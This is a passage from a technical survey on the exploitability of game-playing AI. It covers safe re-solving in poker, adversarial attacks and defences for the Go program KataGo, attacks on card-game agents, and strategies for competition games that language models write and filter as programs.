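The optimal 25% is still outside the allowed range. Brown and Sandholm's improvement, Reach, accounts for the $0.50 sale that a holder with heads passes up by playing. The guesser can afford to give back that much, so the allowed range widens to include everything from 25% to 75%. This depends on the sale really being worth $0.50. A program that re-solves every branch it reaches could change the sale's value too, so the safe version of Reach uses a lower estimate.

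Brown and Sandholm measured the exact exploitability of these methods in the shortened poker game. The table gives it in milliblinds per hand for different numbers of card buckets in the blueprint.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Basic safe re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
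| Maxmargin with Reach | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Reach with estimated payments | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe re-solving worked well with the two coarser blueprints but made the best blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. Basic safe re-solving and Maxmargin with Reach always helped, but they helped less than unsafe re-solving did when it worked.

The method in the last row sets the imaginary payments by estimating what the opponent would earn if both sides played well, instead of what they would earn against the blueprint. It gives up the strict guarantee, because a bad estimate can make the result worse than the blueprint. But value estimates can be good even when the strategy behind them is poor. Solving a simplified game 0.02% the size of the full one produced a strategy that loses 112 milliblinds per hand to a best response. The same solution estimated the second player's expected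 winnings at 35 milliblinds per hand, close to the true value of 37.

Re-solving can also replace translation. In nested re-solving, each time the opponent makes a bet that the blueprint lacks, the program adds the bet and solves the rest of the hand again. Brown and Sandholm tested this by letting one player bet half the pot, three quarters of the pot or the full pot, and leaving the three-quarter bet out of the other player's blueprint. With a leading form of translation, the second player was exploitable for 1,465 milliblinds per hand. The nested methods reduced this to between 119 and 150.

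### Libratus and the changed role of the blueprint

In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top specialists over 20 days and won by 147 milliblinds per hand. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that its precomputed strategy, or blueprint, was detailed for the early rounds but rough for the later ones. Libratus looked up its moves in the first two betting rounds. In the third, it re-solved the rest of the hand with exact cards, and it did so again after every later bet by the opponent. During the match, a third component repaired weaknesses that the opponents had found in the blueprint.

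Libratus thus kept a complete strategy, the blueprint, but gave it a smaller role. With strictly safe re-solving, the new moves cannot make the program more exploitable than the blueprint was. Nobody could have reviewed the calculations behind the moves late in a hand beforehand, but the designers could check the method of calculation in advance, using proofs and exact tests in smaller games.

That safeguard has two weaknesses. Nobody could compute how exploitable the blueprint was in full no-limit hold'em, and if it was about as exploitable as the 2016 programs, a guarantee to do no worse than the blueprint would offer little protection. Nested re-solving also relied on estimated payoffs, so the guarantee was only approximate.

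DeepStack, developed at about the same time, re-solved the position at every turn instead of using a table of moves that could be vetted. Between turns it stored only how likely it was to hold each hand and how much the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand. A neural network estimated the value of positions too far ahead to calculate. Moravčík and colleagues still call the strategy static, because the same calculation in the same situation always gives the same probabilities. Local best response could therefore test DeepStack, and lost more than 350 milliblinds per hand against it. DeepStack did far better on this test than the older programs, but the test gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a strategy is. DeepStack's mathematical guarantee also did not cover the version that played, which considered only a few bet sizes to save time.

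Brown and colleagues later tested a program called Modicum with and without search during play. They built it with just 700 core-hours of advance computation. Playing from its precomputed table alone, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 milliblinds per hand and to Slumbot by 11. With search, running on an ordinary four-core processor, it beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 and Slumbot by 11. These match results don't measure exploitability, but they help explain why designers moved away from fixed tables.

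### No-limit poker in 2025 and 2026

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ended in 2018, and the leading programs now compute their moves during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes GTO Wizard AI as the strongest no-limit program. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 milliblinds per hand over 150,000 hands.

Provost and colleagues let other programs play against it as a public benchmark. In March 2026, the best language model without special help, GPT-5.3, lost 160 milliblinds per hand. GPT-4 had lost 1,362, and always folding lost 646. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) then gave models advice from a library written by expert players, supplying only the parts relevant to each decision. This reduced GPT-5.5's loss from 132 to 57, less than Slumbot lost to the same opponent.

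However, like the old competition, the benchmark can miss exploitable strategies. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it punishes moves that are bad in themselves but not good moves that a player makes too often or too predictably. Similarly, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who chooses at random. Provost and colleagues think that language models are probably highly exploitable because they randomize too little. GPT-5.3, for instance, re-raised an opening bet only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could infer what it held. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a tournament that has the same limitation because it ranks language models by having them play one another.

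Some researchers are moving away from strategies that stay the same from hand to hand. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to use its record of earlier hands against the same opponent. They tested it only in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. In Leduc, it won about one big blind per hand from a set of weak players, twice as much as a similar program without that training.

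Safe re-solving has improved as well. The basic method can have many solutions, including the blueprint itself, and some are much better than others. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) shows that choosing among them more carefully can cut exploitability by more than half. The gains were similar to those of unsafe re-solving, but without the risk of doing worse than the blueprint.

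The guarantee for two players does not extend to games with more players. Pluribus, which plays six-player poker, re-solved without such a guarantee. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) explains that with three players, a program's new strategy can move money from one opponent to another while its own winnings stay the same. The opponent who loses money then has a reason to change strategy, and the usual check can miss this incentive.

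Li and Huang's solution is to check each new strategy during play. After each re-solve, the program calculates an upper bound on how much more any player could now gain by switching strategy. If the bound is too high, the program discards the new strategy and keeps the blueprint. Without this check, 12% of updates were harmful in three-player Leduc hold'em and 80% in three-player Kuhn poker. The check rejected all of them. It also accepted 86% of the updates from standard safe re-solving in Leduc but only 41% in Kuhn, so it can reject many harmless improvements. With six players, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the re-solve.

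## Go and a card game: strong players beaten by trained attackers

Lisý and Bowling's test requires tracking every hand a poker player might hold. In games where neither that test nor an exact calculation is practical, researchers can train an attacker against a frozen copy of the strategy. In the best-known example, a trained attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

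A trained attacker beat the Go program KataGo, even though the attacker loses to amateurs. Go had looked like a favourable case for the defender. It has no hidden information, so players have no need to bluff. KataGo was also already far stronger than any human, and it searches during play, as the newer poker programs do.

### Training against a frozen copy

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

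KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program looks ahead along promising sequences and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The usual measure of this search is visits per move, roughly the number of positions evaluated. The network stays the same from game to game, so KataGo, like DeepStack, is a fixed strategy even though it calculates its moves during play.

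Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, assumed that an attacker can run a copy of KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights. Their attacker used a similar, randomly initialized network. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

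Like KataGo, the attacker searches before it moves. A program trained by self-play usually searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does, but the attacker uses KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves in its search. To save time, it takes each of these moves directly from the network, although the real KataGo would search first.

A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and learns slowly, so Wang and colleagues started the attacker against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a later version or let KataGo search more.

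The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed, and the attacker passed too. Under the rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for that territory because the stray stones were still there. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. Then they trained a second attacker against the patched program.

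### The cyclic attack

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows how the second attacker wins. The attacker builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. When it fills the last one, it captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

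KataGo could save the ring at many points, most simply by capturing the small group inside it. Human amateurs do this easily, but KataGo fails to, and its estimated chance of winning stays high even many moves after the ring can no longer be saved.

Against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, playing at 4,096 visits per move, the attacker won 97.3% of games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays both colours equally often, an optimal player averages zero. KataGo averaged about −0.95, so its exploitability is at least about 0.95, compared with 1 for a program that resigns every game.

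More search weakened the attack, but at ten million visits the attacker still won 72% of games. One likely reason is that the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges rings, looking ahead helps only when the search reaches the capture, and by then the capture may be unavoidable.

Matches against strong players were unlikely to reveal this weakness. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet even amateurs beat the attacker. The attack also worked on several other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to beat KataGo consistently.

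### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three ways of protecting a Go program and trained new attackers against each. The last column of the table gives each attacker's training compute, including that of any older attacker it started from, as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Share of compute |
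|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Same | Original cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
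| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Same | Second new attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

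KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting some of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from handwritten positions with rings in them. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original attacker in 94% of games without search. But researchers kept training the attacker against the improved networks, and it soon won again with rings of slightly different shapes. Wu added positions from two of the newer attacks in February 2024, but another retrained attacker still won 75% of games against the network released that May.

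The gift attack exploits Go's rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board, and doesn't involve rings. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, which the rule prevents. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost then survives. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with the rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

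For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the updated KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI, this robustness did not extend to attackers that KataGo had not trained against.

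The ninth attacker, trained against the final defender, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker outside this series, starting from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use rings and giving it no access to the intermediate defenders. It rediscovered a form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits that they consider enough for superhuman play.

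Training this attacker took 1,401 GPU-days (days on a single V100 processor), less than 5% of the 28,296 that went into the defender. Most of the defender's total was KataGo's original training, however. The defence added about 6,600 GPU-days, including compute for the attackers it used, and the new attacker took about a fifth of that.

The nine rounds made KataGo somewhat harder to beat. The new attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched at 4,096 visits, and its results against deeper search had stopped improving. The original attacker had neither problem against the undefended network. But the defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the defended program lost 66% of its games to the network it started from.

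The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached about the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, without retraining, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

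By the measure in the table, the attack on the vision transformer took almost five times the defender's compute. But the defender had only 563 GPU-days of training, and most of the attacker's compute came from the original attack on KataGo. Retraining the attacker against the new program took about 409 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since the convolutional network has been ruled out. A program that plays only opponents like itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in all those games but fails on groups that form rings.

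Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find, so Tseng and colleagues also define robustness as the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games without searching more per move than the defender. For a 50% win rate, this is at most the computation used to train the defender, because a copy trained in the same way would break even. A successful attack lowers the known upper limit, but a failed attack does not establish a lower limit.

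### Go robustness since 2024

These experiments included no network newer than May 2024, so they do not show how well later versions of KataGo resist attack. Later in 2024, a separate group published ResTNet, which combines convolutional layers with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that it beat a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of ring positions better, but was still vulnerable.

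Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, but producing the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them. Methods that find weaknesses with less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches for game settings where a strategy does badly, without training an attacker. A setting found this way is dangerous only if a real opponent can bring it about.

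Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program update itself while attackers are still learning to exploit it. Attackers would then no longer have a fixed strategy to train against, but tests made before deployment would not cover the updated versions.

### Legends of Code and Magic: a fixed network and a searching agent

The Go results show that search during play does not by itself protect a program from trained attackers, but they do not compare a searching program with an equally strong one that never searches. A study of a card game comes closer to that comparison.

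Legends of Code and Magic is a collectible card game designed for AI competitions. Each player builds a 30-card deck for a battle from a pool of 120 randomly generated cards. Neither player sees the other's hand or knows the order of the remaining cards, which leaves about 2<sup>101</sup> possibilities at the start of the battle. DeepStack could track every possible poker hand separately, but this is too many possibilities for any program to track that way.

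ByteRL, the winner of the 2022 competition, is a fixed network that chooses each move from the current state and the history of the game, without search. It also beat a top-10 player from China at Hearthstone, one of the most popular commercial games of this type. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, then showed that its play in Legends of Code and Magic is highly exploitable. Their trained attacker won about 90% of battles.

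Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, built a search-based agent to play against ByteRL. Its network imitates NeteaseOPD, the runner-up in the same competition. Players in this game finish a whole turn before the other side acts, so the agent first lists promising plans for the turn. It then samples many possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards. For each plan and each version, it plays out one reply by the opponent and uses the network to estimate the chance of winning from there. It carries out the plan with the best average estimate. The whole process fits within the competition's limit of 200 milliseconds per move.

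Game theorists call this kind of search unsound. It treats each sampled version as a game with all cards visible, which ignores the problem that Coin Toss illustrates. Rubin measured several features of the game that suggest the error is usually small. For example, the number of possible hidden states falls quickly as players use their cards, and two sampled versions of the same position usually have the same winner.

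In 10,000 games under the official battle rules, the searching agent won 51.35% against ByteRL (95% confidence interval 50.37% to 52.33%). The same network without search won 26.8%.

Rubin then repeated Haluška and Schmid's attack on ByteRL and applied the same procedure to two versions of the searching agent. Each attacker trained for 250 rounds against a frozen defender, using a fixed set of 32 decks.

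| Defender | Attacker's win rate at the end of training | Highest win rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 sampled versions of the hidden cards | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 sampled versions | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Under the scoring used for the Go games, ByteRL's exploitability is at least 0.80, while the attacks on the searching agents establish lower bounds of only 0.24 and 0.39. The programs are about equal head to head, so a match would not have revealed this large gap. The result also goes against the worry that unsound search might win more games while leaving the player easier to exploit.

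However, the experiment does not show that search caused the difference, because Rubin never attacked the searching agent's network with search turned off. That network learned from a different program and may be less exploitable than ByteRL for reasons unrelated to search.

The searching agents also had the attacker's deck list, which makes hidden cards easier to guess. In other tests against ByteRL, using the opponent's deck list instead of treating every available card as equally likely raised the agent's win rate from 50.5% to 59.6%. The version that matched ByteRL in the official games did not have the deck list, and Rubin did not attack that version.

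Rubin ran the attack only once against each defender, so it is unclear whether the agent with more sampled versions did worse than the one with fewer by chance or because of a real effect. The attack may also work especially well on ByteRL, since Haluška and Schmid developed it for that program. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests of six defences against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings, though the tests did not involve board or card games. The lists of the strongest 5% of attackers against each defence had little overlap. An attack that works well on one strategy can therefore fail on another that is no safer.

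Rubin also tested only part of the game, leaving out deck building. ByteRL chose the cards for both players, who then played with identical decks. The searching agent ran on a graphics processor that the organizers may not have allowed. It used about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, more than three times the competition's limit, while ByteRL needs about 37 megabytes.

### A fixed network for Generals.io and a searching one for Stratego

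A fixed network can do very well against people, even if search makes strategies harder to exploit. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each sees only the cells next to their own territory, and a new turn begins every half second.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with 15.35 million parameters for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only by playing against itself. The network then played on the game's public ladder for two months, unchanged and running on a laptop's processor. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. Against opponents in the highest rating group, it won about 70%. It won 189 of 256 games, some of them played after the two months, against the player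 whom the community considers the best ever.

Stratego has much more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible configurations, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) presents Ataraxos, a program that combines a self-play network with search. Before each move, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos then plays out its possible moves against many of these predictions and shifts its choice toward the moves that turned out well. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1.

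Sokota and colleagues also tested how much search helps. In Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network alone played 50 games against Niemeijer, winning 26, losing 21 and drawing 3. In 50 more games with search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5. If draws count as half a win, its score rose from 55% to 67%, although Niemeijer had already had 50 games to learn how the network plays.

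Search can also make a player much worse. On a common rating scale for the full game, the Stratego network scored 2,095 alone and 2,218 with search. The rating fell to 1,733 when the search ran without its usual penalty for departing too far from the network's own choices. The search assumes that the opponent plays as the network does, and without the penalty it chose moves that worked only against such an opponent. Unsafe re-solving in poker can fail in a similar way.

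### What success against people shows

Neither paper's main text reports a test against a trained attacker. Both programs played against people and existing programs, so neither has a figure comparable to the 90.1% for ByteRL. There is some reason for optimism because, as Straka and colleagues note, Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned training of this general kind produces strategies with low exploitability in smaller games, where it can be measured exactly. It is unknown whether this holds for Stratego or Generals.io.

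The value of a test against human players depends on what the players know and how hard they try. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022. Sokota and colleagues point out that most of the leading players had left that site. Those who remained did not know they were facing a program, or that it played a fixed strategy and would repeat its mistakes. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

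The match against Niemeijer was a much harder test. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, received $100 for every win and $50 for every draw, and had three weeks to prepare between games. He therefore had the chance and the motive to find any weakness that an expert could find in 20 games. The result is good evidence that people will struggle to beat Ataraxos in the near future.

Games against human experts are weaker evidence about the worst case. Twenty games are very few compared with the number an attacker plays in training, and human experts mostly look for mistakes that make sense to them. The cyclic attack in Go involves play so poor that it loses to amateurs, so a professional would have had little reason to try it. Results against humans can also go out of date suddenly. KataGo was superhuman against people who did not know about the cyclic attack, but experts who studied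 the attack could then beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Anyone with a copy of the Generals.io network could run the missing test with fairly little compute, because Straka and colleagues have released a simulator that plays more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. The test would take longer for Ataraxos, which takes about a second to choose each move. The attacker could instead train against the network without search, but the attack might not carry over to the full program. The original attack on KataGo carried over to much deeper search, but several later ones did not.

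### Attackers in games that are not zero-sum

All the attacks described so far took place in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, doing well and hurting the defender are different aims. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker rewarded for hurting its partner in a cooperative game will refuse to cooperate. Every strategy fails against such a partner, so the designer learns nothing from the failure that could be used to fix the strategy.

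The proposed remedy is to accept only attackers whose behaviour would be the best response to at least one strategy the other player might use. This changes nothing in zero-sum games. In a cooperative game, it excludes pure sabotage but still allows a partner who is wrong about how the other player will act.

In the van negotiation, the attacker that most hurts a seller who holds firm is a buyer who always counters. Lauffer and colleagues' rule would allow this attacker, because countering is the best response to a soft seller. The test would then show how much the seller loses by holding firm when a buyer thinks it is a bluff.

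## Capture the flag: strategies written as programs by language models

A neural network that plays Stratego or Generals.io is a complete strategy, but nobody can read it. A language model can instead write many complete strategies as ordinary computer programs. A simulator plays each program against a set of opponents, and the designers keep only the best few. This is the closest existing practice to generating and filtering whole strategies.

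Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used this method to enter a capture-the-flag competition for simulated and real vehicles. Their system, FAMOU, wrote a program that came first in one part and third in another.

### How a short program covers a huge game

Two teams of three vehicles play on a field 160 metres long and 80 metres wide, with a flag at each end. A vehicle picks up the enemy flag by coming within 10 metres of it and scores by carrying it back to one of its own corners. Defenders can tag enemies who enter their half, which sends those enemies back to restart. A game lasts 600 seconds, and the competition ranks teams by total captures.

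At each step, a vehicle chooses one of 23 headings or stops, so a team of three has 24<sup>3</sup>, or 13,824, joint moves. Even at one decision per second, a team has about 10<sup>2,484</sup> possible sequences of moves over a game, not counting the other side's moves.

A program copes with this by calculating an action from the current situation instead of listing situations. Li and colleagues print a simple 217-line program whose rules for each vehicle, in order, are roughly these:

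1. After a tag, stop.
2. If carrying the enemy flag, go to the nearest home corner.
3. If an enemy has the flag and this vehicle is on its own half, chase that enemy.
4. If fewer than three enemies are active, go for the enemy flag.
5. Otherwise, attackers go for the enemy flag. The defender chases the nearest intruder within 50 metres or, if there is none, patrols near its own flag.

The program is a complete strategy in the textbook sense because it has an action for every position, including those its own earlier moves should have ruled out. The last rule ensures this by applying whenever the others don't.

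The drawback is that each rule treats a vast number of positions alike, as card buckets do in poker. An attacker following these rules drives straight at the flag even if a defender is in the way. One of FAMOU's later programs fixes this by sending the vehicle towards a temporary target 50 metres away, at 45 degrees to its original course, when an enemy blocks the route.

### How FAMOU generates and screens programs

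Li and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning, but the resulting strategies were no better than handwritten rules. They then gave a language model four handwritten programs to improve.

FAMOU keeps an archive of programs and repeatedly picks one to revise. It picks the program with the highest value of

$$\bar{s}+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

where s̄ is the program's average score, n is the number of times FAMOU has already picked it, N is the total number of picks, and c controls how much to favour neglected programs. The language model receives the code, the rules of the game and the results against each opponent. It returns a complete new program, usually with 500 to 1,700 lines. If the file is valid, FAMOU plays it three times against each opponent and adds it to the archive. A run consists of 400 such iterations.

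A candidate's score is a weighted average of its results against the opponent pool. The pool starts with the competition's standard program and four handwritten ones, apparently the same four that supply the starting code. FAMOU adds each new champion to the pool, so later candidates have to beat earlier winners as well as the original opponents.

FAMOU also doubles the weight of the opponent that is hardest for the champion to beat. Suppose five opponents each count for 20%, and the champion wins 90% of its games against four of them and 30% against the fifth. Its score is 78%. Doubling the fifth opponent's weight to 40% leaves 15% for each of the others and lowers the score to 66%. Raising the win rate against the fifth opponent by 10 percentage points now adds four points to the score instead of two. The weight needs a cap, because a third doubling in a row would raise it from 80% to 160%.

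Three games are too few to measure a program's strength reliably. If its true win rate against an opponent is 60%, its measured win rate has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points over three games, compared with 11 over twenty. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.11 between three-game scores and scores from 20 to 40 games. The significance level they report suggests that they compared only about 15 programs, so the true correlation could be much higher. Even so, a filter that relied on three games would often promote lucky programs, so FAMOU plays twenty games against each opponent before it confirms a champion.

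### Overfitting to the opponent pool

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two similar systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which kept the same opponents throughout. Each system ran three times with each of two language models. The final programs then played the five original opponents and five others not used in selection. The table gives average win rates.

| System | Language model | Original opponents | Unseen opponents |
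|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve looked slightly better than FAMOU against the original opponents, but it won only about a third of its games against the new ones. The paper's rough strength ratings give no sign that the new opponents were stronger. ShinkaEvolve's programs had probably learned to exploit habits of the five opponents they trained on.

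FAMOU's programs lost fewer points, although with Gemini they still lost about 25. The averages also hide weaker results against some opponents. With DeepSeek, FAMOU won more than 70% of its games against eight of the ten opponents, so it averaged less than 60% against the other two.

It is harder to say which part of FAMOU made the difference. The comparison gave each system the same number of iterations, but FAMOU used more computation because it played extra games. In tests with Gemini, Li and colleagues also removed each component in turn. Their combined measure of wins and scoring margin fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without champions in the pool, to 0.424 without the doubled weights, and to 0.385 without the longer tests. With all three removed, it was 0.432, higher than when only the longer tests or only the doubled weights were removed. Each of these figures comes from a single run, while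 the three full runs with Gemini had a standard deviation of 0.108. Only removing the longer tests lowered the measure by more than that.

The competition was a more independent test because other teams wrote the opponents. FAMOU's program came first in the round-robin on physical hardware and third in simulation. The hardware result suggests that the program did not depend heavily on errors in the simulator.

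Li and colleagues do not report training an attacker against the program, so its worst-case performance is still unknown, as it is for the Stratego and Generals.io programs.

### When strategies beat each other in a circle

Adding champions to the pool also helps in non-transitive games, where A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A filter that keeps any candidate that beats the latest champion can replace rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock again, without making progress.

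Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied this in Core War, a game in which two or more small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. They first had a language model evolve a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Between them, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs, but on average a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9%.

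They then ran the process in rounds, with each new program evolving against earlier champions. Using up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest reduced the number of three-way circles by 77%. Over the rounds, programs also got better at beating human-written opponents they had never played. One of the best programs beat or tied about 85% of these opponents.

A different remedy is to keep several programs and choose among them at random. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the mixture of existing programs that does best when the programs play one another. A language model then writes a new program to beat that mixture, and the process repeats. If the programs were rock, paper and scissors, the mixture would play each one a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

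Hennes and colleagues tested the method on matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions, none of which they had used in training. The version that searched most thoroughly for new programs won by an average of 50 points and lost by 25 to its toughest opponent. A simpler version won by an average of 160 but lost by 38 in its worst match. A comparable method that trained neural networks lost by an average of 109 and by 423 in its worst match.

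### Other tournaments between written strategies

In *PolicyEvolve*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a language model revise a program until it wins more than 60% of its games against a pool of programs, and then add it to the pool. They tested this on a wrestling game in which two balls try to push each other out of a ring. After 20 improvements, the program won every match against a random player and three programs from simpler methods, but each pairing played only ten matches.

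Candidates may also have faced a narrower range of opponents than the pool contained. PolicyEvolve chooses opponents with probability proportional to e<sup>R</sup>, where R is a chess-style rating that starts at about 1,200. Under this formula as printed, a program rated ten points above another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so candidates would face the top-rated programs almost exclusively.

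Unit tests, which check that code returns correct results on set examples, are a poor substitute for games, though some designers screen programs with them. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) had 18 language models write programs for nine games and puzzles. The rank correlation between passing the tests at the first attempt and doing well in the tournaments was only 0.23. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first attempts passed 94.8% of the tests, but its programs won 21.0% of their matches. DeepSeek-R1 passed 87.9% of the tests and won 39.6% of its matches, the highest win rate of any model.

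A tournament between programs written by people and by language models shows how weak unselected programs can be. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, Danassis and Goel (2025) used a game in which two delivery companies bid for jobs and then plan routes for their vans. The lowest bid wins each job, and the company with the higher profit wins the match. Forty programs by language models played 12 by students from a 2020 course and five simple baselines, in about 38,000 matches.

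Programs written by students took the first five places. The best student program won 96.6% of its matches, and the best program by a language model won 85.2%. Thirty-three of the 40 language-model programs finished below a baseline that estimates the average cost of ten random jobs and bids that amount for every job. When Danassis and Goel asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning student's program, the new version came tenth.

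The comparison favored the students, however, because only their programs had been selected for performance. Eight had reached the last eight of a class tournament, and the other four had done well against the baselines. The machine-written programs only had to run without obvious bugs. The language models also date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of what current models can write.

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each across six games, and could revise their programs between rounds. They often used revised programs without screening them first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about a fifth.

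Yang and colleagues also had models climb a ladder of fixed, human-written programs, revising their code as they went. No model reached the top, but GPT-5 mini came close, getting past 260 of 264 opponents in Core War. This is surprising because it had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models when they played one another. This may be partly because the human programs never changed, which gave the model several rounds to adapt to each one. If so, even a fairly weak programmer can beat a strong fixed strategy after a few attempts. Reporting the best of five runs also inflates the ladder scores.

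### Programs that search during play

A program can compare possible actions and choose between them during play, rather than follow a list of fixed instructions as people who prefer generate-and-filter to an agent may expect. Language models have written such programs without being specifically asked to.

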